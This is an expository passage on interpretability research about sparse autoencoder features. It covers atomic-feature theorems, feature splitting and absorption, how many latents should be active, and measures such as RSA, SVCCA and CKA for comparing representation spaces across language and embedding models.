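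Researchers can't use any of this to decide when to stop splitting features, because the basic theorems compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allow the rival's size and sparsity to vary. They start from a postulate, which is that every activation vector is exactly

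f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M directions of length one and z(x) has at most K non-zero entries, all positive. They call the directions and their activations atoms. They also require the lower half of the restricted isometry property,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed positive number. Two codes with K active atoms differ in at most 2K places, so this guarantees that codes that are far apart give vectors that are far apart.

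Peng and colleagues then prove that any dictionary that also reproduces every vector exactly, however large, must use at least K latents on some input. If it has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K on some input. If it has exactly M latents and never uses more than K on an input, it is the atomic dictionary with its latents in a different order.

The result for smaller dictionaries is new. Its proof links each atom to the rival latents that rebuild it. Suppose the rival always uses fewer than 2K latents. Any K atoms can occur together, so fewer than 2K latents must be enough to rebuild all of them. A group of up to 2K atoms also needs at least as many latents as it has atoms, because their directions are independent. A new lemma in graph theory shows that if both facts hold for these small groups, every atom can be given its own latent. The rival therefore has at least M latents.

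Leaving out atoms usually increases the number of active latents needed by much more than a factor of two. For almost every set of atoms in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10 per cent smaller than the atomic one would need at least 309 active latents on some input to stay exact.

This conclusion depends on a strong condition that Peng and colleagues call richness, which requires every set of K atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues used to explain atomicity meet neither requirement. No object is both red and blue, and if colours and shapes are only present or absent, the nine-latent dictionary of combinations reproduces every object with one latent instead of two. In that case, the theorem doesn't rule out the "blue square" latent. It could do so only if strengths varied, because a single direction can't reproduce an object that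 is strongly blue and only vaguely square. Parent and child features also violate richness, because the child never occurs without the parent.

### Which atoms does a small dictionary find?

Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and probably have fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i occurs. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m-th. Consider any dictionary with m latents, at most K active, whose error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. It recovers atom i, meaning that one latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs, whenever

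pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover the same common atoms plus some rarer ones. The proof has four steps:

1. A dictionary made of the m most common atoms misses only the rarer ones, so its error is at most proportional to T(m). The trained dictionary can't be much worse.
2. If atom i is far more common than T(m), the trained dictionary must reconstruct most combinations that include it accurately.
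3. For each of these combinations, a single set of K latents must span nearly the same space. In principle, the dictionary could patch the space together from many different sets. The isometry property prevents this because nearby vectors must have similar codes. Peng and colleagues zoom in on smaller and smaller regions, pinning down one active latent at a time until they have all K.
4. Atom i is the only atom that all these combinations share, so their sets of latents share exactly one latent, which must point almost along atom i.

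The last step requires every atom to occur sometimes without each other atom. If two atoms always occurred together, no dictionary could separate them.

The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the i-th most common atom occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. Then T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(1−α), and the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to

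m^(1 − 1/α)

If α is 1.6, this is m to the power of 0.375. Ignoring constants, this gives about 23 atoms for 4,096 latents and 83 for 131,072. Doubling the number of latents adds only about 30 per cent more atoms.

The constants weaken the theorem's guarantee further. With 32 active atoms per input, the smallest number Peng and colleagues used in their tests, C in the published proof is greater than 10⁷⁷, so the theorem as proved covers no atoms at any practical width. They say the bound is probably far from the best possible, and SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of atoms. The theorem is more useful as an argument for why common atoms should be stable than as an estimate of how many an SAE finds.

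### Why a parent feature can vanish and return

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. In this version, a large enough dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, and each latent fires on nearly the same inputs as its feature. This seems to conflict with feature splitting, in which the general latent disappears as dictionaries grow, but Peng and colleagues argue that splitting happens only at intermediate sizes and that the parent's latent returns in larger dictionaries. They call this mesoscale feature splitting.

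Their example is a family of atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose the three directions are perpendicular, every pet is either a cat or a dog with equal probability, and each atom present has a random strength of 1 or 2.

| Latents for the family | Their directions | Fires on every pet? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 pet + 0.40 cat + 0.40 dog | Yes | 1.42 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | Neither does | 0.25 |
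| 3 | pet; cat; dog | "pet" does | 0 |

A single latent has to represent both cats and dogs, so it mostly follows what they share and looks like a "pet" latent. With two latents, using one for cats and one for dogs gives an error of 0.25 if only one fires at a time, but no latent fires on all pets. Keeping "pet" and adding "cat" instead leaves every dog without its own component and gives an error of 1.25. With three latents, the dictionary can represent each atom separately, and the "pet" latent returns.

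The last row also requires two latents to be active at once. If the SAE allows only one, adding a third latent can't restore "pet", so too strict a sparsity limit can cause splitting at any width. The strengths must also vary, because if they were all 1, two latents would reconstruct the inputs exactly without a third.

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. In SAEs for an embedding model, they found that a broad latent for words starting with "a" split into narrower ones at a larger SAE size and reappeared at a still larger one. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, the best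 latent for "a" fired on at least 93 per cent of each group. Molecules could also explain some polysemantic latents. One latent in an SAE of 4,096 responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest SAE. However, the researchers used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so these examples can't show that those latents are indivisible.

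Absorption could also remove the parent from a large dictionary. The hierarchical theorem rules this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. Suppose the parent has a strength of 0.3 and the child 0.8. A latent that adds both in equal amounts fires at 0.8 to match the child, which adds 0.5 too much of the parent. The parent's latent would have to fire at −0.5 to correct this, but activations can't be negative. If the two strengths were always equal, as in the earlier examples of absorption, the parent's latent could stay off. Whether absorption occurs in large SAEs therefore depends on the relative strengths of parents and children in real models.

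### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two such models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The SAEs had nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, with 32 active latents in the narrowest and 128 in the widest.

The theory's first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, as about 70 per cent of directions did for the SAEs with 4,096 latents. For comparison, the researchers retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from a different random seed:

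| Latents | Match in an SAE of the same width with another seed | Match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, enlarging the dictionary leaves only slightly more latents without a match than changing the seed does. This is good evidence that larger SAEs don't replace every latent with finer fragments. Latents that fired more often were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle would suggest.

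The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different text should share the features that are common in both. Across five collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of SAE directions matched between any two. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because a change in the data can rotate them freely when several have similar variance.

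The third prediction is that large SAEs recover parents and children together. The researchers tested this on three known hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified its members in one half of the data, then measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

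They also searched the largest Gemini SAE for pairs in which one latent (the parent) usually fires whenever another (the child) does, and found 114,762. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. The parent has to fire on only a little over 70 per cent of the child's inputs, so there could still be a good deal of absorption. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, includes a fourth prediction, that different embedding models should share features.

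### Does persistence mean a feature is indivisible?

Comparing the directions of latents can't by itself separate atoms from arbitrary divisions, because a latent can persist without being an atom. Suppose a small SAE covers a circular feature with seven evenly spaced latents and a larger one covers it with 24. Each of the seven lies within 7.5 degrees of one of the 24, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99. All seven count as persistent, although the larger SAE has divided every one of them. Comparing activations would reveal the division, because the correlation between matched latents is only about 0.5 if only one latent fires at a time. Peng and colleagues also found fairly high persistence when they compared activations, so circular features can't explain most of their result.

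Common compounds could persist too. One latent in the largest Gemini SAE fires on the sentence that American food labels use to explain percentages of daily values. The sentence presumably contains many ideas, but they nearly always occur together, so training any SAE on enough such text favors giving the sentence a latent. The theorems assume that cases like this don't occur, but they do occur in real text.

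A bigger problem is that nobody knows K, the true number of active atoms. The recovery principle assumes that the SAE uses exactly K active latents, and that K is a property of the model that doesn't change with dictionary size. In the main tests, however, larger dictionaries had more active latents. This may be sensible, since a small dictionary contains fewer of the atoms present on each input, but it means that the tests varied dictionary size and the number of active latents together. When the researchers raised the number of active latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs to 128, the number used in the largest SAEs, persistence fell from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent for Gemini and from 69.4 to 63.6 per cent for Nemotron.

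The same change removed the evidence for mesoscale splitting. With 128 active latents at every width, the parent latent for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly. This conclusion fits the single-latent version of the pet example, but it weakens the claim that a parent returns because the dictionary is wide enough.

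The seed results are compatible with the theory but don't support its claim of uniqueness. Common atoms should be stable across runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rare ones will be, so runs can differ on those. Frequency can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Song and colleagues found imperfect agreement even among latents that fired tens of thousands of times during training. The theory's predictions are also hard to refute, because we can't calculate how many latents should persist without knowing M, K or the atoms' frequencies. Almost any figure well above zero would count as a success.

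Peng and colleagues tested text embeddings and left the activations inside language models as the natural next step. An embedding summarises a whole text, while an activation vector belongs to one token and also carries whatever later layers need to predict the next token. A stable set of features in embeddings would make a similar set in language models more plausible, but most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from language models.

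### How many latents should be active?

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value, and that an SAE learns the wrong features at any other value. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off in which more active latents give better reconstructions and fewer give simpler explanations.

Suppose that on some inputs an SAE uses a latent for feature A and has no room left for feature B. The decoder's constant offset can add B's average over all inputs, say 0.4, to every reconstruction. If B is present with strength 1 on 60 per cent of these inputs, their reconstructions are short of B by 0.2 on average. Adding 0.2 of B to A's direction corrects the average and lowers the mean squared error by 0.04. If B is present on only 20 per cent of these inputs, subtracting 0.2 of B gives the same improvement. In both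 cases, the SAE reconstructs better with a latent that mixes the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw both kinds of mixing in simulations with five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. They started one SAE at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, slightly too low, and training moved it away from that dictionary. Each latent gained a positive amount of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of any that tended not to. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, so better training won't help.

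In a larger simulation with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction and sparsity would therefore discard the correct one. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. SAEs that began training with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it to 11, whereas those that began with too low an L0 kept many wrong latents after the researchers raised it.

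To find the correct L0 without knowing the features, they measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features become more similar, so the average should be lowest near the true L0, as it was in the simulations. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 tasks in which a classifier had to detect a concept from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

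This is decent evidence that common settings are too sparse, but it doesn't identify one correct value. For one layer of Gemma, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad settings. The measure also favours dictionaries with unrelated directions, which suits the simulated features but may not suit a real model's. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so different latents may need different thresholds. JumpReLU SAEs already allow this, and in the simulations they settled near the true L0 under a wide range of penalty weights.

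The result matters for the atomic theory because SAEs with the wrong number of active latents can consistently learn the same mixtures of features. For example, two SAEs with too few active latents can combine the same features if they learn from the same correlations. Peng and colleagues suspect that the SAEs Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had too few. The figure of 200 active latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for two language models may not apply to embeddings, so we can't say whether 32 to 128 was too few there.

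### Optimal dictionaries without true features

The theorems so far assume that true sparse features exist and give conditions under which an SAE finds them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) does not assume this. It derives conditions that a dictionary must satisfy, for any data, if no small change to it lowers the usual loss with an L1 penalty. These conditions jointly constrain the directions of each pair of latents and the inputs on which they fire.

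Dorrell proves a bound on the cosine similarity of two latents' directions. The bound uses the first latent's activations, shifted to average zero and scaled so that "off" becomes −1. The cosine similarity, with its sign reversed, must lie between the lowest and highest of these scaled values on inputs where the second latent is off. For example, if the first latent fires at strength 1 on 25 per cent of inputs, "on" becomes 3. If it is independent of the second, its values on those inputs range from −1 to 3, which permits any cosine similarity.

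If the first latent is "labrador" and the second is "dog", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the only value is −1. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two share a direction. Splitting "dog" into breeds avoids this, because the latents no longer fire together. Absorption also avoids it, by turning "dog" into "any dog that isn't a labrador". Either can appear even if the network itself represents both "dog" and "labrador".

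Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired often enough to check, no pair violated it on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, for instance, a latent for French loanwords fired whenever a latent for words like "as" did. This suggests that training removed strict hierarchies between latents on the kind of text the SAE learned from, rather than that language has no such hierarchies. But the condition is easy to pass because it depends on extreme values. A pair can pass because of one stray token on which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog".

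The result is compatible with the theorem that large SAEs recover both parents and children, because the two use different losses. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but don't penalise their strength. If an input contains K atoms and the SAE may use K latents, giving the parent its own latent doesn't increase the loss. An L1 penalty grows with every unit of activation, and absorption lowers it by reducing the total activation.

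The two approaches also disagree about whether splitting ends. Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary can reach the lowest possible L1 loss with one latent for each activation vector, because a dedicated latent needs less total activation, as in the first section's worked example. Vectors that lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent. When he trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. In general, adding latents stops helping once no reconstruction misses its vector by more than a distance λ, where the loss is

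‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ × (sum of activations)

Whether splitting stops can depend on the loss, even when the network activations are the same. Suppose two perpendicular atoms vary freely in strength, ignoring the offset. If two latents can be active and there is no L1 penalty, latents along the two atomic directions reproduce every vector exactly, so splitting stops at two. With the penalty, each latent's activation is too small by λ, so the reconstruction is off by 1.41λ when both are active. A single latent pointing along the vector would be off by only λ, so adding one lowers the loss. If further latents reduce the angle between neighbours to φ, vectors that use both neighbours are still off by λ/cos(φ/2). This is greater than λ for every angle above zero, so splitting never stops.

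## Can the similarity of two whole feature spaces be formalised?

Cosine similarity can compare two dictionaries only if they share an activation space, and different language models don't. Their activation vectors may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates need not correspond. We can still compare how features are arranged within each space, for example by checking whether "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "giraffe" in both. If every capable model arranged its features alike, this would be some evidence that the features come from the subject matter rather than from a particular model or SAE.

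### Do two spaces need matching axes?

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that two concepts are similar in meaning if their vectors are close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who called this view state-space semantics, objected in 1992 that it explains similarity only within a single space. To compare two people's concepts of a dog, we would first have to know that the dimensions of their spaces mean the same things, which already requires comparing meanings across spaces.

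Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reply that comparing two networks doesn't require matching their dimensions. They give both networks the same m inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlate the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The lists have the same length however many neurons each network has. Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole space doesn't change its distances, and scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

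They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 light readings from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the readings as decimals, some as binary digits and some as bumps of activity across several units. A fourth group received only each sample's number in a list ordered by colour. Networks with the same kind of input but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different inputs from the first three kinds were above 0.8, even though the binary inputs themselves had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two.

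So networks can have similar distances without having the same inputs or weights. But these networks all learned the same five labels, and this alone could produce high correlations. Suppose each network mapped all readings of each colour to its own point, and the positions of the five points did not depend on which colours are alike. About a fifth of the distances would be zero in both networks. If the rest varied independently by about 20 per cent around their average, the expected correlation would still be about 0.83.

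Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that the method compares the wrong kind of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, but they had asked about dimensions of meaning, such as how heavy or how animate a thing is. In their example, one person classifies objects only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another person uses these dimensions and also animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet the two people hardly have the same concept of a rock.

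This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we can match a smaller space with part of a larger one. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's method, because distances in the second person's space would reflect animacy, so the two lists of distances would differ. Their method doesn't require us to choose dimensions, but we do have to choose which concepts to compare, and that choice affects how much the lists differ. If we choose only kinds of rock, and the second person thinks they are all equally animate, the distances are identical.

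Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity could replace sameness even if we could measure it. Being comatose is similar to being dead, but a comatose man is not dead, so we can't work out when "he is dead" is true from knowing only what "dead" is similar to. Similar states may also have different effects. Neurons that make an animal flee when they fire in a certain pattern may not have that effect inside a larger brain, because the effect depends on what they are connected to.

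One of their objections describes a problem similar to feature splitting. A space describes concepts in terms of its dimensions but doesn't explain how those dimensions relate to each other, so the more dimensions it has, the fewer facts about meaning it captures. In the extreme case, every concept is its own dimension and the space explains nothing, as with an SAE that has a separate latent for every input.

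### Three ways to score two spaces

Modern measures compare two tables, X and Y. Each has one row for each of n items and one column for each dimension of its space. Both tables must list the same items in the same order. In the formulas below, each column has a mean of zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's method. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced it to neuroscience as a way to compare brain recordings with computer models when nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. It computes the distances within each space,

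Dᵢⱼ(X) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and then correlates D(X) with D(Y) over all pairs of items. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the distances rank.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares directions instead of distances. The underlying method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds a direction a₁ in the first space and b₁ in the second for which the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of the top k correlations:

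SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/k, where ρᵢ = corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ)

Before this, SVCCA drops the directions along which the items vary least, since these are mostly noise.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares dot products. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, it has become the de facto standard in machine learning. Its formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

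where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between two lists, one containing the dot products of all pairs of items in the first space and the other containing those in the second.

The measures can disagree completely, even for only three concepts. Suppose that in one space A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. In a second space, the corresponding distances are 6, 8 and 10. In a third, they are 5, 3 and 4.

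| Measure | Changes to a space that don't affect the score | Score for 6, 8, 10 | Score for 5, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Moving, rotating, reflecting, uniform scaling | 1 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Moving, rotating, reflecting, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.65 |
| CCA | Moving, any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |

All three measures score the second space as identical to the first, although the two have no axes in common. The third space contains the same right triangle as the first, but with the concepts at different corners, so RSA gives it a negative score. CCA gives it a perfect score, because a linear map combined with a shift can turn any triangle into any other. SVCCA also gives it a 1 if it keeps both dimensions. When SVCCA drops dimensions, only the changes in the first two rows are sure to leave its score the same, because stretching a direction can affect whether SVCCA keeps it.

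Some theory supports ignoring differences between representations that a linear map can account for. In a family of models that includes language models, if two models make identical predictions and the data are varied enough, their representations can differ only by certain invertible linear maps. But real models never make identical predictions, and the theorem doesn't imply that the distances between features are preserved.

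Some neuroscientists think distances are the wrong thing to compare. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that ordinary RSA can't capture the shape of a space. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) extend RSA to include topology, the aspects of shape that survive stretching and bending. For a feature like the day of the week, whether two models both have a closed loop may matter more than whether the distances around it agree.

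### Comparing latents across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied RSA and SVCCA to latents instead of inputs. Their hypothesis was that SAEs for different models may learn different latents but still arrange them in similar ways. Each row of X and Y is a latent's decoder direction. With inputs, researchers know which rows belong together because both models read the same text. With latents, they have to find the pairs first. The procedure has four steps:

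1. Run both models on the same text, between 22,500 and 30,000 tokens in most of the tests, and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or the end of a text, pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents share a partner.
3. Compute SVCCA and RSA for the decoder directions that remain.
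4. Shuffle the pairs at random, usually 100 times, and compare the scores.

About 20 per cent of pairs typically remained after the second step. Almost all the layers, except the first layer of each model, scored higher than the shuffled pairs, with p-values below 0.01 in most cases. Middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004. For a late layer of two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Lan and colleagues kept 7 per cent of pairs and found an SVCCA of 0.3.

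They also compared groups of latents about a single subject. The SVCCA scores in the table compare Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and two generations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each other, using one middle layer from each model.

| Subject | Pythia pairs | Score | Shuffled | Gemma pairs | Score | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
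| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every group except the countries in Gemma scored clearly higher than its shuffled pairs (p = 0.07 for the countries). This test is stricter than the one for whole layers because it shuffles latents within a subject, such as "January" and "Tuesday" within the calendar. The results suggest that the similarity between the models goes beyond which latents belong to which subject. Every group also scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size.

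The gap between SVCCA and RSA is harder to interpret. An RSA score of 0.195 is far above chance, but the ranking of distances in one model still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other's ranking. The spaces look much more alike under SVCCA, which allows them to be stretched. Which score is more relevant depends on the use. Someone who wants to transfer a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour) from one model to another can fit a linear map first, so SVCCA may be good enough.

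RSA may also be a poor test of whether two models share features. If decoder directions have length one, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so their distances are all close to 1.41 and hardly vary, which leaves little to correlate. Two models with the same perpendicular features would score about zero. But two SAEs that split the same features would have similar families of overlapping latents, which would raise the score. If larger dictionaries separate these families into unrelated atoms, as Peng and colleagues expect, the score could fall as the features improve.

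Both models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer, which the pairing method requires. Lan and colleagues conclude that the features models learn are only "weakly universal", because many latents in each SAE had no good counterpart.

### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids pairing by training a single list of latents for four language models. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and each has about a billion parameters and its own tokenizer. A program cuts the training text into stretches that end at the same place for all four models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so each latent in the shared list has four decoder directions, one per model.

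In half of the training steps, the SAE selects which latents fire using the activations of all four models, weighted equally. In the other half, it uses the activations of one model picked at random to select the latents for all four, so that it also works with one model alone. The loss measures how well each model's activations can be rebuilt from its own latent activations and from those of the other three.

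When latents were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for four separate SAEs. Rebuilding one model's activation vectors from another model's latent activations explained 74.9 per cent. For every pair of models, this method explained more variance than the best linear map with an offset between the two activation spaces. A sparse list of features therefore captures some similarity between models that a linear map misses and that measures like CCA would also miss.

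The median latent's activations had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, and the correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs whose latents were paired after training. When 128 latents per token were selected independently for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The training rewards agreement between models, so these numbers are less impressive than they look.

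Adding a new model is a better test. The researchers trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze the list, and then trained an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. When the first three models determined which latents fired and the fourth supplied only their strengths, the reconstruction explained 94 to 96 per cent as much variance as the fourth model's own SAE. The fourth model had no influence on the list, so this is good evidence that the models can use much the same features. But they might not use those features on their own, since the new encoder learned to match which latents fired for the other models.

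The latents' functions are less similar across models. The researchers scored how each latent relates to the text that activates it and how it affects the model's output. Across pairs of models, these scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. They conclude that a latent can have the same meaning in two models but function differently in each, a conclusion close to Fodor and Lepore's point about neurons in a larger brain.

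A shared latent may still be divisible. SharedSAE has two latents for the word "United", and its researchers warn that the number of latents overstates the number of concepts. Three runs with different seeds reconstructed activations almost equally well, but this alone doesn't show that they learned the same latents.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow and training methods improve, their representation spaces become more alike, even between image models and text models. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality.

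*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests a version for features. The activations of two models might be

f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x)

with different directions A and A′ but the same feature values z. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call such shared features platonic atoms, and suggest that larger models learn a growing share of them. To look for some, they compared the SAEs with 131,072 latents for their two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. About 11,000 latents had a match in the other SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in computer code and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

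Matches this specific are unlikely to be coincidences, but they make up only 8 per cent of each dictionary at the stricter threshold and 21 per cent at the looser one. Some of the remaining latents probably lack a match because SAEs are unstable, not because the models differ, since changing only the seed left nearly half the latents unmatched in a Gemini SAE a quarter as wide. Comparing two full-width runs that differ only in seed would show how many of the missing matches are due to differences between the models.

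Evidence for the broader hypothesis is mixed. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which models became more alike as they grew, by more than their improving accuracy could explain. *SharedSAE* describes the extent of convergence as contested and cites a 2026 paper by Sophia Koepke and colleagues that re-examined it for images and text. The SAE results don't test whether models become more alike as they grow, because SharedSAE's original four models were all about the same size and the embedding experiment compared only one pair.

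Even strong convergence between models might arise either because the world has natural divisions that any good model has to learn, or because the models learned from much the same human writing. Milkvetch species are a natural category for botanists, but a model could learn the category because people write about those plants together. Which explanation is right may not matter for finding out what a given model represents, but it does matter for the claim that there is one correct set of features for any model.

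### Does a high score identify the features?

Two models can share every feature and still have dissimilar spaces. Suppose both have the same two features, with perpendicular directions in the first model and directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 in the second. One text has only the first feature, another has only the second, and a third has both, always at strength 1. In the first model, the first two texts are 1.41 apart, and each is 1 from the third. In the second model, the first two texts are 0.63 apart, and the other distances are still 1. The features' activations match perfectly across the models, but RSA gives a score of −1.

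Something like this may happen in real SAEs. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA of only 0.03. The atomic theory allows this, because it requires different sparse codes to produce clearly different vectors but doesn't fix the angles between atoms.

Even a perfect similarity score between two activation spaces wouldn't show where to stop decomposing them. If the spaces match perfectly after a rotation, we can rotate any dictionary for one to work for the other, with the same L0 and error. This is true of the dictionary with six latents for colours and shapes, the one with nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", and a lookup table with one latent per input. A perfect score would mean that if the first model has a unique set of atomic features, the second has the same set, but it wouldn't show which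 directions those are. The activations may still favour one set of directions because it gives sparser codes, but RSA, SVCCA and CKA don't measure sparsity.

Matching latents directly avoids this problem, because each latent is already a particular direction. But the matches depend on how finely each SAE divides the space. Suppose two models represent coloured shapes identically, and all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common. One SAE learns a latent for each colour and each shape, six in total, while the other learns one for each combination. "Blue" fires on a third of the objects and "blue square" on a ninth, so their activation correlation is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs have no latents in common, even though the models' representations are identical. If both SAEs had learned the nine combinations, all nine would match perfectly. A large number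 of matches therefore shows that two SAEs divide their spaces in the same way, possibly because they have the same loss and a similar number of latents.

Choosing the pairs first can also raise the score. In the example with three concepts, distances of 5, 3 and 4 gave an RSA score of −0.5, but the corners of two triangles can be paired in six ways, and at least one of these always scores 0.5 or more unless either triangle is equilateral. Lan and colleagues paired features by their activations and scored them by their decoder directions, so they didn't choose pairs to raise the score in this way. But they kept only about the best-matched fifth of the pairs, and they report that removing punctuation and similar pairs raised the scores considerably. Shuffling the surviving pairs shows that the pairing carries information, but it doesn't correct for leaving out the rest of the dictionary, so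 a score of 0.70 describes the part of the two SAEs that matches best.

Similar feature spaces also don't show that two models compute in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrate that representational similarity analysis can mislead researchers about mechanism when they compare complex systems such as brains and image classifiers. A model's later layers may use only some of the directions in a layer, so two models with identical distances at that layer could use different directions. To find out which directions a model uses, researchers have to change them and trace the effects through the rest of the network.

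## Does the model's own computation show where to stop?

Researchers can also test whether a feature needs splitting by changing a direction and tracing the effects. Under the functional criterion, they should stop splitting once the rest of the model responds to the feature as a single unit.

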